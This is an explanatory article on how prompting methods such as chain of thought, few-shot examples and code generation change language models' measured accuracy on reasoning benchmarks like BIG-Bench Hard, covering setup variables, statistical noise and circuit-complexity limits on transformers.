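# How prompting methods change measured reasoning accuracy in language models, and why capability evaluations can understate them

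## What a reasoning score measures

A language model is a computer program that generates text by continuing the text it is given. That text, called the prompt, can include instructions, examples and a question. To find out how well a model reasons, researchers run it on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and report the share it gets right. These scores are the usual evidence for claims that a model can solve logic puzzles, for example, and for the more consequential claims that it can't.

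A prompting method is a general way of putting questions to a model, such as asking for the answer straight away or asking for the reasoning first. The same model can score close to random guessing on a set of questions under one method and close to perfect under another. A low score may therefore mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the test failed to bring it out. Researchers call bringing out a model's abilities elicitation, and the elicitation gap is the difference between the score under a test's own settings and the score under the best settings allowed.

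### The setup behind a score

Five things go into a score:

- M, the model, including its exact version and the service that runs it;
- p, the prompt template into which each question goes;
- s, the sampling settings, which control how much randomness enters the choice of each next token (a token is a word or a piece of one);
- L, the output limit, meaning the most tokens the model may write;
- r, the marking rule, which extracts an answer from the output and returns 1 if it is right and 0 if not.

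For n questions q₁ … qₙ with right answers a₁ … aₙ, accuracy is then

A(M, p, s, L, r) = (1/n) · Σ r(yᵢ, aᵢ)

where yᵢ is the text that M writes in reply to p(qᵢ) under s and L. Nobody ever measures A(M). People write as if they had, and mostly this does no harm, but sometimes the other four terms matter more than the first.

In *ThinkJev*, Ding, Yang and Liu (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B, an open model that can answer immediately or reason first, on multiple-choice problems in date arithmetic, counting, chained rules and similar tasks. The model got 52.3% right with no reasoning and 87.5% with up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning. Both conditions used the same questions and read the answer from the probabilities the model assigned to the option letters at the answer position, so the 35-point gain came from what is in effect a change in L. Testers do have a reason to prefer direct answers, because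 they are much faster. On a smaller model of the same family, a direct answer took about 0.15 seconds and a reasoned one took a median of 30 seconds.

Usually the differences are harder to trace. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark tests, measured an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Anthropic had reported 65%, but Epoch AI got 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. It blamed differing settings but couldn't say which, since testers often don't publish their prompt or temperature (a setting that controls how random the model's output is). Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* sorts the things that can vary into how the benchmark runs and how the tester accesses the model. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, Epoch AI rates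 two of them as high-impact, the company serving the model and the scaffold. A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory or repeated attempts.

When testers specify the whole setup, scores reproduce very well. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) reports that one small model scored 19.95 on a published protocol with the researchers' own software and 19.81 on the official leaderboard. For a larger model, three separate measurements fell between 34.89 and 35.01. The ten-point disagreements come almost entirely from differences in setup.

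### The prompting methods

Direct answering requires the model to answer without writing any reasoning first. A chain of thought is a series of reasoning steps that the model writes before its final answer.

A zero-shot prompt contains the question and perhaps instructions, but no solved examples. A few-shot prompt puts a few solved examples before the question. Either kind of prompt can let the model reason before it answers or require an immediate answer, so labelling a score only "few-shot" doesn't show whether the model could reason first.

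In multi-agent prompting, several copies of a model, or several different models, exchange messages or take on roles before producing one answer. The notation above covers this if p includes the whole arrangement, but such a p may use many times as much text as a single reply.

### Two puzzles

Object tracking asks who holds what after a series of swaps:

> Alice, Bob and Claire each hold a ball. Alice has the red ball, Bob has the blue ball and Claire has the green ball. First, Alice and Bob swap balls. Then Bob and Claire swap balls. Then Alice and Claire swap balls. Which ball does Claire hold at the end? (A) red (B) blue (C) green

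After the first swap, Alice has blue and Bob has red. After the second, Bob has green and Claire has red. After the third, Alice has red and Claire has blue, so the answer is B. Each step is easy on its own, but the puzzle is a test because each swap acts on the result of the one before, so an early mistake usually makes the answer wrong.

Logical deduction asks for an order that fits some clues:

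> A shelf holds three books: a white one, a grey one and a brown one. The white book is to the left of the brown book. The grey book is second from the left. Which book is the rightmost? (A) white (B) grey (C) brown

Grey is in the middle, so white and brown are at the ends, and white has to be on the left. The answer is C.

Both puzzles come in versions with three, five and seven objects, and with as many answer options. Random guessing therefore scores 33.3%, 20% and 14.3%. A score of 33% means nothing on the three-object version and is more than twice the chance level on the seven-object one. To put the sizes on one scale, some testers rescale each score so that chance becomes 0 and perfection stays at 100:

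rescaled score = 100 · (A − c) / (1 − c), where c is the chance level.

The choice of scale changes how large a drop in accuracy looks. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) lists Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, at 40.4% on logical deduction with five objects and 31.2% with seven, a drop of about 9 points. If the scores are rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 100, they become 25.5 and 19.7, a drop of about 6.

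### BIG-Bench Hard and its replacement

Both puzzles belong to BIG-Bench Hard, for years one of the standard reasoning tests. It consists of 23 tasks from BIG-Bench, a much larger collection that researchers at many institutions wrote together. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the selection criteria: no language model had beaten the average human rater on the task, it had more than 100 examples, and marking was simple, by exact match or multiple choice. Most tasks have 250 questions, but object tracking and logical deduction have 750 each, with 250 for each of three puzzle sizes.

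*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes the first criterion as models falling short of the human raters under standard few-shot prompting, where the solved examples show answers without reasoning. The BIG-Bench Hard researchers then tried examples with the reasoning written out, and Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, passed the average rater on 17 of the 23 tasks. So "hard" meant hard under a certain p, and the label no longer held for most of the tasks once the prompt changed.

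Later users of the benchmark haven't settled on one setup either. *Don't Train It, Write It* follows the protocol of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, while Zollicoffer and colleagues wrote their own. Here is what each does with the same tracking puzzles:

| | Leaderboard protocol, in *Don't Train It, Write It* | Zollicoffer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt (p) | three solved examples | no examples; an instruction to solve step by step |
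| Sampling (s) | none, since the model writes nothing | temperature 0.3, ten replies per question |
| Output limit (L) | no output | 2,048 tokens |
| Answer (r) | the option with the highest length-adjusted probability | a last line that begins "Final Answer:" |

Both are reasonable ways to test object tracking, but a reader would learn almost nothing about which model was better by comparing a score from one with a score from the other. The puzzles leave little room for tricks. Zollicoffer and colleagues report that a puzzle with N people has N swaps, everyone takes part in at least one, and the same two people never swap twice in a row.

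By early 2025, leading models had passed 90% on BIG-Bench Hard. The benchmark is saturated, meaning that several models score too close to the maximum for their scores to distinguish them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a survey that found signs of saturation on nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks.

Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues responded in 2025 with *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, which replaces each of the 23 tasks with a harder one that requires a similar skill. In the published abstract, the best general-purpose model scores 23.9% and the best reasoning model (a model trained to produce a chain of thought by itself before answering) scores 54.2%. An earlier version of the abstract gives 9.8% and 44.8%. The lower figures are harmonic averages, which weak tasks reduce sharply. For example, a model that scores 90% on one task and 10% on another has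 an ordinary average of 50% and a harmonic average of 18%. Anyone who quotes a score on this benchmark therefore needs to state which average it is.

Scores have risen sharply since then. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* model card lists 74.4% for that model and 19.3% for its predecessor, Gemma 3 27B, which ran without reasoning. These are probably ordinary averages rather than harmonic means, because the Gemma 3 figure is close to the ordinary accuracy of 20.3% that *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) reports for Llama-3.3-70B, another older model that answers without trained reasoning. That model's harmonic mean is only 8.7%. Gemma 4 31B is a mid-sized model that anyone can download, so 74.4% is better read as a lower bound for the strongest systems. *General365* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) describes the older general-reasoning tests as almost saturated, although it also says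 that BIG-Bench Extra Hard remains substantially difficult. On the paper's own benchmark of 365 hand-written problems and 1,095 variants produced with a language model's help, the best of 26 models scored 62.8%.

At the other end of the range, small models score very low on it. *ReSyn* (2026) compares models of around 7 billion parameters with two trivial strategies. One picks at random from the right answers to other questions in the same task, and the other always gives the task's most common answer. An ordinary instruction-trained model did worse than the second strategy, so chance level is sometimes too high to serve as a floor. A marking rule can also lower a score by itself. In *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, the rule could not extract an answer from 58.3% of GPT-OSS 20B's outputs.

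### How much of a score is noise

Suppose a model gets 125 of 250 tracking puzzles right. On a fresh batch of 250 from the same generator it would get a slightly different number. The standard error, the typical size of that wobble, is

SE = √(A(1 − A)/n) = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 250) ≈ 0.032

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the score is 50% plus or minus about 6 points. Pooling all 750 tracking puzzles narrows this to 3.6 points. A good many published "improvements" from a new prompt are smaller than that.

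The interval applies only to more puzzles of the same kind. Liu and colleagues had a model rate, from 0 to 5, how closely the reasoning behind each problem resembled that behind its nearest neighbour. BIG-Bench Hard averaged 4.71 and BIG-Bench Extra Hard 4.80, against 2.16 for their own set. Two hundred and fifty ball-swapping puzzles measure ball-swapping ability fairly precisely, but they are a narrow sample of reasoning.

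Some of the wobble comes from which questions the test happens to contain, and some from the model, which may answer the same question differently on a second try. Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the two. With K answers per question,

SE² = (1/n) · (variance between questions + average variance within a question / K).

Two models can both score 50%, yet repeated sampling may make only one of the scores more precise. If the first model always gets the same half of the questions right, asking again changes nothing and its standard error stays at 3.2 points. If the second has a 50% chance of getting each question right, sampling ten answers per question cuts its standard error to 1 point. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends such resampling and recommends that developers report standard errors next to their scores.

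Reported standard errors may understate the uncertainty in a score. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If that held for the tracking example, the 6 points of uncertainty would be 10 to 15. It's unclear how far the finding applies to puzzles with one right option and mechanical marking, but 6 points is best treated as the minimum uncertainty.

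Comparing two prompts calls for a different sum, because both can run on the same questions. Say the first prompt gets 125 of 250 right and the second gets 140, a gain of 6 points. Treat these as two unrelated scores, and the interval on the difference is plus or minus 8.7 points, so the gain could easily be luck. But a puzzle that is hard under one prompt tends to be hard under the other, and the paired formula takes credit for that:

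Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 · Cov(A, B)

where A and B stand for the two prompts' accuracies. In practice this means going through the questions one at a time and counting the ones that changed. If the second prompt fixed 20 answers and broke 5, the interval shrinks to 3.8 points and the gain is very unlikely to be luck. If it fixed 60 and broke 45, the interval is 8 points and the same gain of 15 answers proves little. The two percentages are identical in both cases, so only the question-by-question counts can tell them apart. Wang calls the extra power free, and it is: the tester already has the data.

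Rewordings of one puzzle don't count as extra questions in this calculation, since a model that fails one version will often fail the rest, so *A Calibrated Instrument* resamples each question together with all its paraphrases. Testing two equally good prompts separately on each of 23 tasks would produce about one false difference on average at the customary 5% threshold. *ReSyn* uses a 1% threshold for its paired comparisons of models.

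## Answering at once or reasoning in steps

When a model may write before it answers, it can solve the ball-swapping puzzle like this:

1. Start: Alice red, Bob blue, Claire green.
2. Alice and Bob swap: Alice blue, Bob red, Claire green.
3. Bob and Claire swap: Alice blue, Bob green, Claire red.
4. Alice and Claire swap: Alice red, Bob green, Claire blue.
5. Claire has the blue ball, so the answer is B.

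Each of the first four lines records which ball every person holds at that moment. To write line 4, the model needs only line 3 and the last swap, and each swap only exchanges two colours. Adding people makes the lines longer and adding swaps makes the list longer, but no single step gets much harder.

A direct answer has no such lines, so the model has to deal with all three swaps internally first.

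### The limit set by the layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers for every token, using the lower layer's lists for that token and the tokens before it. The top layer's list for the last token determines what the model writes next. A layer can only use results from the layers below it, so something worked out in layer 20 is available to layer 21 but not to layer 19. If each swap depends on the result of the one before, the number of layers limits how many swaps the model can work through before it answers.

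Writing out steps gets around this limit because the model reads its own output. Once it has written "Bob red", those words are part of its input, and the bottom layer can use them like any other text. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. The network's depth limits how many operations can follow one another without written steps, but writing T steps raises that limit to T.

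The extra text has to record something to help, though. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Wei and colleagues in which a model wrote a row of dots about as long as the reasoning would have been. It did no better than when answering directly. The dots give the network more places to compute, but they don't store intermediate results, such as who holds which ball.

### Tracking as composing permutations

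A model that answers at once does have a shortcut. Number the people 1 to 3, and each swap becomes a permutation, a list of whose ball each person now has. The swap between Alice and Bob is (2, 1, 3): Alice gets what person 2 had, Bob gets what person 1 had and Claire keeps hers. Doing one permutation σ and then another, π, amounts to a single permutation:

σ ∘ π = (σ_π₁, σ_π₂, …, σ_πₙ)

For the puzzle this gives

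(2, 1, 3) ∘ (1, 3, 2) = (2, 3, 1)

(2, 3, 1) ∘ (3, 2, 1) = (1, 3, 2)

and (1, 3, 2) is just a swap between Bob and Claire. The three swaps together do the work of one.

No colour appears in that calculation, so the network doesn't have to process the swaps in order. It can combine swaps 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6 at the same time, and then combine the results. Seven swaps take three rounds instead of seven, and n swaps take about log₂ n. A model with several dozen layers has room for three rounds, if training has led it to use its layers that way.

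Still, log₂ n keeps growing, so a long enough sequence would exhaust any fixed number of layers unless there is an even better shortcut. Whether one exists is an open problem about circuits, networks of simple logic gates that complexity theorists use as a model of parallel computation. Two classes of problems matter here:

- TC0 contains the problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve with a polynomial number of gates. A gate may take any number of inputs, and one kind, the majority gate, outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1.
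- NC1 contains the problems that circuits can solve when each gate takes at most two inputs but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Combining swaps in pairs is a method of this kind.

Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Most complexity theorists believe that the reverse is false.

In 1986 Barrington proved that composing permutations of five objects is complete for NC1, meaning that very simple circuits can translate any other NC1 problem into it. If TC0 circuits, which have fixed depth, could track five objects through sequences of any length, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Allowing only swaps doesn't make the problem easier, because any rearrangement of five objects can be made with at most four swaps.

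Li and colleagues apply this to transformers with two theorems. The first places transformers with a fixed number of layers and no written steps inside TC0, provided that the numbers inside the network have about log n bits of precision. The second shows that a transformer with T written steps can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can. In the proof, the model computes one gate per step, looking up the values of the gate's two inputs in the text so far and writing down the output. Tracking n swaps needs a number of gates proportional to n, so it needs a chain of thought of about that length. If TC0 and NC1 differ, the two theorems together imply that a fixed-depth transformer can track five objects through arbitrarily long sequences when it writes the steps down, but not otherwise.

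A chain of only about log n tokens does not lift the TC0 limit, because there are so few possible texts that a circuit could try them all in parallel. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) similarly finds that a logarithmic number of steps adds little power, while a linear number adds more on sequential problems.

### How far the theory reaches

For several reasons, none of this proves that models must fail at object tracking when they answer at once.

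The argument assumes that TC0 and NC1 differ, which seems to be still unproved as of early December 2026. As recently as March 2026, *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) improved on a decade-old lower bound for circuits only two levels deep. Separating the two classes requires a bound that holds at every fixed depth, but the bound could be small. It would be enough to prove that, for at least one NC1-complete problem, circuits of every fixed depth need, say, n^1.01 connections between gates. A proof could come suddenly. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes AI-generated proofs from November 2026 of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, and of a lower bound on matrix multiplication that Aaronson had not expected to be much easier than P ≠ NP.

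The argument also depends on the number of objects, because Barrington's theorem requires at least five. Permutations of three or four objects form solvable groups, which have a simpler structure, and composing them is in TC0 at any length. So the argument doesn't apply to the Claire puzzle, however many swaps it has.

A stricter version of this limit needs no unproved assumption. Real models compute with numbers of a fixed size, such as 16 bits, and round after every operation. Li and colleagues show that under this condition a transformer without written steps falls into AC0, a class like TC0 but without majority gates. AC0 circuits provably can't compute whether a long string contains an odd or even number of 1s. Tracking two people who either swap or don't swap at each turn is the same problem, so such a model fails even at this once the sequence of turns is long enough.

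The theorems apply to sequences of unlimited length and don't give a length at which a particular model will fail, whereas BIG-Bench Hard's puzzles have only three, five or seven swaps. The theorems also concern what a network could do with some setting of its weights, and a trained model may fall well short of that. If a model scores at chance on seven swaps when it answers directly, the most likely explanation is that training never produced the shortcut.

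Li and colleagues also ran experiments, which are more informative here than their theorems. They trained small transformers from scratch to compose permutations of five elements, some with the partial results written out as a chain of thought. To rule out the possibility that the chain helped only by giving the models more to learn from, they trained others to predict the same partial results alongside the input, without feeding them back in. Only the models with a real chain of thought learned the task well. The others mostly stayed around 20% accuracy, the rate expected from guessing a number from 1 to 5. On addition modulo 7, which parallel computation handles easily, shallow models without a chain did well at moderate lengths. The benefit therefore depended on whether the task was serial, as the theory predicts.

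### "Let's think step by step"

In 2022 it was not obvious that an ordinary language model would write useful steps without someone showing it how. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that one sentence was enough. Their method calls the model twice:

1. The first prompt contains the question, followed by "A: Let's think step by step." The model continues from there and writes its reasoning.
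2. The second prompt contains the question, the same sentence, the reasoning that the model just wrote, and a closing phrase such as "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is". The model completes the phrase, and the first capital letter in its reply counts as its answer.

The second call is there because free-form text doesn't reliably end in a form a program can grade. The baseline used only an answer phrase, with no reasoning before it.

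On three-object tracking, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 31.3% when it answered at once and 52.4% when it reasoned in steps. The direct answers were no better than guessing. On a scale where chance is 0 and a perfect score is 100, the two results are about −3 and 29. Anyone who had tested this model only with direct answers would have concluded that it couldn't track objects.

But 52.4% is hardly mastery, and a rough calculation shows how slips add up. Suppose the model updates the state correctly with probability p at each swap, and any slip leaves the final answer to luck. Accuracy on three swaps is then

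p³ + (1 − p³)/3

which equals 52.4% when p is about 0.66. On this simple model, text-davinci-002 botched one swap in three. At p = 0.99 the score would be 98% on three objects and three swaps, and 94% on seven of each. Writing the steps down removes the limit on depth, but it makes the answer depend on every line being right.

On other tasks, the effect ranged from a large gain to a small loss. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems. In the coin-flip task, where four people in turn either flip a coin or leave it alone, accuracy rose from 53.8% to 87.8% with a plain answer phrase. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, it fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. Worked examples led to even higher accuracy on the arithmetic tasks.

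### Where written steps help

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) checked whether that uneven pattern holds in general. They went through 4,642 conference papers and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answering on the same model and data. Together, these papers contained 1,218 comparisons.

| Kind of task | Average gain from chain of thought |
|---|---|
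| Symbolic and algorithmic | 14.2 points |
| Mathematics | 12.3 points |
| Logical reasoning | 6.9 points |
| Everything else | 0.7 points (56.1% to 56.8%) |

Object tracking belongs in the top row, because a short program can solve it. The bottom row includes questions such as where on a river someone could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day. These questions have no intermediate results to record and use later, so it makes sense that writing out steps doesn't help.

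The researchers then tested 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as much as 95% of the total gain from reasoning in steps came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. Some of the datasets fall between symbolic and everyday reasoning. In MuSR's object-placement stories, for example, the model must work out where a character will look for an item, given who saw it being moved. This requires tracking the item and judging what each character could have noticed.

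These averages mix strong and weak models and easy and hard tasks, so they are a poor guide to any single case. As Sprague and colleagues note, the comparison is also uneven because a chain of thought uses much more computation than a direct answer. A stricter comparison would give direct answering the same amount of computation, for example by combining the answers from several prompts.

Models used to answer a plain question directly, but by 2024 many newer models were writing out steps on reasoning problems without being asked, and reasoning models do so by design. To measure direct answering, a tester now has to tell the model not to write out steps. Sprague and colleagues told the models to answer immediately and then checked that the answer came early in the output.

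Under that kind of restriction, the gap has narrowed for larger models on easy puzzles. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, report these scores on logical deduction with three objects:

| Model | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 39.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.8% | 77.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 59.6% | 50.0% |
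| Qwen3-4B | 83.2% | 98.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 86.4% | 95.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94.0% | 100.0% |

Llama-3.3-70B can evidently work out the order of three books on a shelf without writing out its reasoning. The smallest model relies heavily on written steps, since its direct answers are barely above chance.

Gemma-3-4B is the exception, but another part of the same study suggests that its lower score doesn't reflect a lack of ability. He and colleagues searched inside each model for features, patterns of internal activity, that were more active under step-by-step prompts than under direct ones. They then artificially increased the activity of one such feature as the model began its reply. With both the step-by-step prompt and this intervention, Gemma-3-4B scored 80.8%.

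The same intervention can replace the instruction to reason in steps. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 24.5% to 73.3% even though the prompt still asked for a direct answer. He and colleagues take this as evidence of a reasoning ability that the usual prompt merely triggers, and argue that the features do more than make replies longer. That may be right, but the average reply also grew from 17 tokens to 83, so the model was still writing out its work.

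Step-by-step prompts lowered all six models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. One model fell from 41.9% to 19.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The replies averaged 495 tokens and varied little in length, so an output limit of about 512 tokens probably cut off the reasoning before any answer appeared.

### Writing a program instead

Sprague and colleagues split reasoning tasks into planning, which turns the question into formal statements, and execution, which works out their consequences. Chain of thought, in which the model writes out its steps, mainly improved execution. Accuracy was higher still when the model wrote the plan and a conventional solver executed it.

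For the Claire puzzle, a Python program is enough:

```
holds = {"Alice": "red", "Bob": "blue", "Claire": "green"}
for a, b in [("Alice", "Bob"), ("Bob", "Claire"), ("Alice", "Claire")]:
    holds[a], holds[b] = holds[b], holds[a]
print(holds["Claire"])
```

It prints "blue". The model only has to copy the starting position and the list of swaps correctly, and the computer never loses track.

The alternative is a formal specification, in which the model states what must be true and a solver finds values that fit. This works well for logical deduction. The book puzzle needs three variables for the positions, plus the conditions that all three differ, that white is less than brown and that grey equals 2. The method is poorly suited to tracking, because a solver of this kind has no built-in way to represent the order of events. The model has to create a separate variable for each person at each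 moment, twelve in total for the Claire puzzle, and also state that anyone outside a swap keeps what they had.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Excel in Complex Logical Reasoning with Formal Language?*, compared these formats without giving solved examples. The models included QwQ-32B, which is a reasoning model, and GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, which are not. In the "text" condition, the models got only the question and could reason freely in words, so this condition does not test direct answering. In the other conditions, they wrote Python, input for the theorem prover Z3, or a constraint satisfaction problem (CSP) for a Python library, and had three rounds to correct their code.

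| Puzzle | Model | Text | Python | Z3 | CSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking, 3 objects | QwQ-32B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| | GPT-4o | 100.0 | 100.0 | 55.6 | 53.6 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 89.2 | 0.4 | 35.6 | 22.0 |
| Tracking, 5 objects | QwQ-32B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 98.0 |
| | GPT-4o | 98.4 | 100.0 | 82.0 | 36.8 |
| Tracking, 7 objects | QwQ-32B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 99.2 |
| | GPT-4o | 100.0 | 99.6 | 82.4 | 41.6 |
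| Deduction, 3 objects | QwQ-32B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| | GPT-4o | 99.2 | 95.2 | 92.8 | 99.6 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 89.6 | 74.4 | 48.8 | 72.4 |
| Deduction, 5 objects | QwQ-32B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 98.0 |
| | GPT-4o | 93.2 | 94.0 | 87.6 | 96.4 |
| Deduction, 7 objects | QwQ-32B | 99.2 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| | GPT-4o | 88.8 | 88.0 | 84.8 | 96.8 |

The text column shows how much accuracy had improved since 2022. GPT-4o solved all 250 seven-object tracking puzzles in plain words, which under the simple model above means it got at most about one swap in 500 wrong.

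Formal output reduced accuracy most when tracking puzzles had to be translated into a constraint language, which is awkward to do. With CSP, GPT-4o's accuracy on seven objects fell from 100% to 41.6%. About a quarter of its specifications failed to run, and many of those that ran gave a wrong answer. With Z3, every specification for three-object tracking ran, but only 55.6% were right. GPT-4o did better on five and seven objects than on three, which would be very hard to explain if the difficulty lay in the puzzle itself.

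Qwen2.5-7B's result with Python is even stranger. The model solved 89.2% of these puzzles in words but only 0.4%, or one in 250, with Python, even though all its programs ran. Guessing would have got a third of them right, so the programs must have shared a systematic fault, perhaps in the swapping code or in what they printed.

The format helped in two cases. CSP, which is designed for problems like seven-object deduction, raised GPT-4o's score on that task from 88.8% to 96.8%. Python doubled GPT-4o's score on the much harder tracking task from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, from 29.5% to 59.0%. That task presumably takes so many steps that a model working in words makes mistakes, so it helps to have a computer carry out the steps. QwQ-32B's score on the same task fell from 41.5% in text to 0.5% in Python, because only 2% of its programs ran. Its lengthy reasoning may have used up the 16,000-token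 limit before it finished a program.

Across all tasks, text had the highest average for all three models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average fell from 52.3% in text to 24.8% with CSP. Much of that drop seems to come from unfamiliarity with the notation. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of this model, first on general data alone and then with about 28,000 added examples, most of them in the formal languages. The added examples raised its CSP average from 20% to 37% and its text average by only 3 points.

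## Worked examples in the prompt

A solved example in a few-shot prompt can convey the form of the answer, what the task is, and a method for solving it. Here is a tracking puzzle with only its answer:

> Dan, Eve and Fay each hold a book. Dan has the atlas, Eve has the novel and Fay has the diary. First, Dan and Fay swap books. Then Eve and Dan swap books. Then Fay and Eve swap books. Which book does Dan hold at the end? (A) atlas (B) novel (C) diary
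>
> Answer: (B)

With reasoning, the same example would end like this:

> Answer: At the start, Dan has the atlas, Eve the novel and Fay the diary. After the first swap, Dan has the diary, Eve the novel and Fay the atlas. After the second, Dan has the novel, Eve the diary and Fay the atlas. After the third, Dan has the novel, Eve the atlas and Fay the diary. The answer is (B).

In a full prompt, several such examples come first, then a new puzzle such as Claire's, and the model continues from there.

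The answer-only version shows the model that its answer should be only a letter in brackets. It also reveals a little about the task, since Dan started with the atlas and the right answer is the novel, but it doesn't show how to reach that answer. Eight answers with three options each have only 3⁸ = 6,561 possible combinations, so they might help a model choose among procedures it has already learned, but they could hardly teach it a new one.

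The reasoned version demonstrates a method, which is to write down which book each person has after every swap. It also leads the model to write out steps of its own, because models tend to imitate the layout of the text before them. An instruction to reason in steps can have this second effect without any examples. Comparing reasoned examples with answer-only ones therefore changes both whether the model is shown a method and whether it writes out steps.

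### Examples and steps in 2022

Kojima and colleagues separated the two effects on GSM8K, the set of grade-school arithmetic problems. These are their scores for text-davinci-002:

| | No examples | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 10.4% | 15.6% |
| Reasoning in steps | 40.7% | 48.7% |

Reasoning in steps added 30 points without examples and 33 with them. Examples added only 5 points without steps and 8 with them. Google's PaLM 540B showed a similar pattern, although examples helped it more once it reasoned in steps (from 43.0% to 56.9%). These results were new at the time, because the paper that introduced chain of thought had reported no results without examples.

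Using eight examples instead of two raised text-davinci-002's score only when the examples included reasoning. With answer-only examples, the model scored 15.6% either way, so two were apparently enough to show that the answer should be a bare number. With reasoning included, its score rose from 41.3% to 48.7%.

Examples from the wrong task can be much worse than no examples. On MultiArith, the model scored 78.7% when told to think step by step without examples, but only 27.0% when the prompt instead contained reasoned examples from CommonsenseQA. Those examples end in an option letter, whereas MultiArith answers are numbers. The same examples lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points on AQUA-RAT, a set of algebra problems that do have lettered options. The wrong answer format therefore appears to have hidden most of the model's arithmetic ability on MultiArith.

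### Which parts of an example matter

Madaan, Hermann and Yazdanbakhsh (2023), in *What makes Chain-of-Thought Prompting Effective?*, altered one feature of the examples at a time and left the test questions alone. Besides GSM8K, they used questions about dates, lists of nine digits to sort, and sports questions, which ask whether a sentence such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line" is plausible. The scores below, in percent, are for PaLM-62B:

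| What the examples contained | GSM8K | Sports | Dates | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 10.1 | 71.1 | 31.6 | 46.0 |
| Correct reasoning | 27.4 | 93.7 | 45.2 | 60.6 |
| Placeholders, such as Greek letters for numbers | 25.7 | 92.1 | 37.4 | 61.8 |
| Wrong reasoning, such as 5 + 4 = 7 | 24.4 | 46.0 | 44.8 | 64.8 |
| The bare pattern, such as 5 + 4 = 9 with no words | 10.0 | 74.1 | 33.5 | 46.0 |
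| Unusual word order | 23.2 | 68.3 | 30.8 | not tested |

Putting wrong sums in the examples lowered the GSM8K score by only 3 points. Putting wrong facts in the sports examples, such as calling a basketball player a soccer player, cut the score by half. Madaan and colleagues attribute the difference to how clearly the question itself shows what to do. A word problem clearly calls for a calculation, but the sports examples have to show that the task is to check whether the player and the action belong to the same sport. They conclude that examples mostly prompt a model to do a task it can already do.

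That fits most of the table, but the result from examples with wrong sums doesn't show that the method in an example is irrelevant. An example with 5 + 4 = 7 gets the arithmetic wrong but still restates the quantities and combines them before giving an answer. When the examples kept the equation but dropped the words that connect it to the question, the whole gain on GSM8K disappeared.

Word order in the examples mattered because a model works from what it has already written. The altered sports examples had sentences like "A basketball player, Jamal Murray is", which name the sport before the player. A model that copies this order must choose a sport before it has written the player's name. Even an ordinary grammatical change, rewriting the reasoning in the passive voice, lowered Codex's score on GSM8K by 12.6 points, to 53.0%.

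### Why newer models gain less

By 2025, worked examples had stopped helping many models on school mathematics. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and models from the Llama, Gemma and Ministral families, on GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, so the comparison isolated the effect of the examples.

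The examples appeared to help on GSM8K because of how replies were marked. The standard marking script took the last number in a reply as the answer, even when the model had put its answer in a box as instructed. In one reply, the box contained the right answer, 6, but the script recorded 12. The examples ended with "So the answer is" and the number, which led models to finish in a way the script could read. When Cheng and colleagues changed the script to read the box, the zero-shot prompt scored higher than all the few-shot prompts in that comparison.

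They also blanked out parts of the examples while still using the old script. Scores fell as more of each example was removed, but keeping just the closing phrase still helped. With everything blanked out, accuracy returned to the zero-shot level. Much of the apparent gain in reasoning came from the script being able to read more of the answers.

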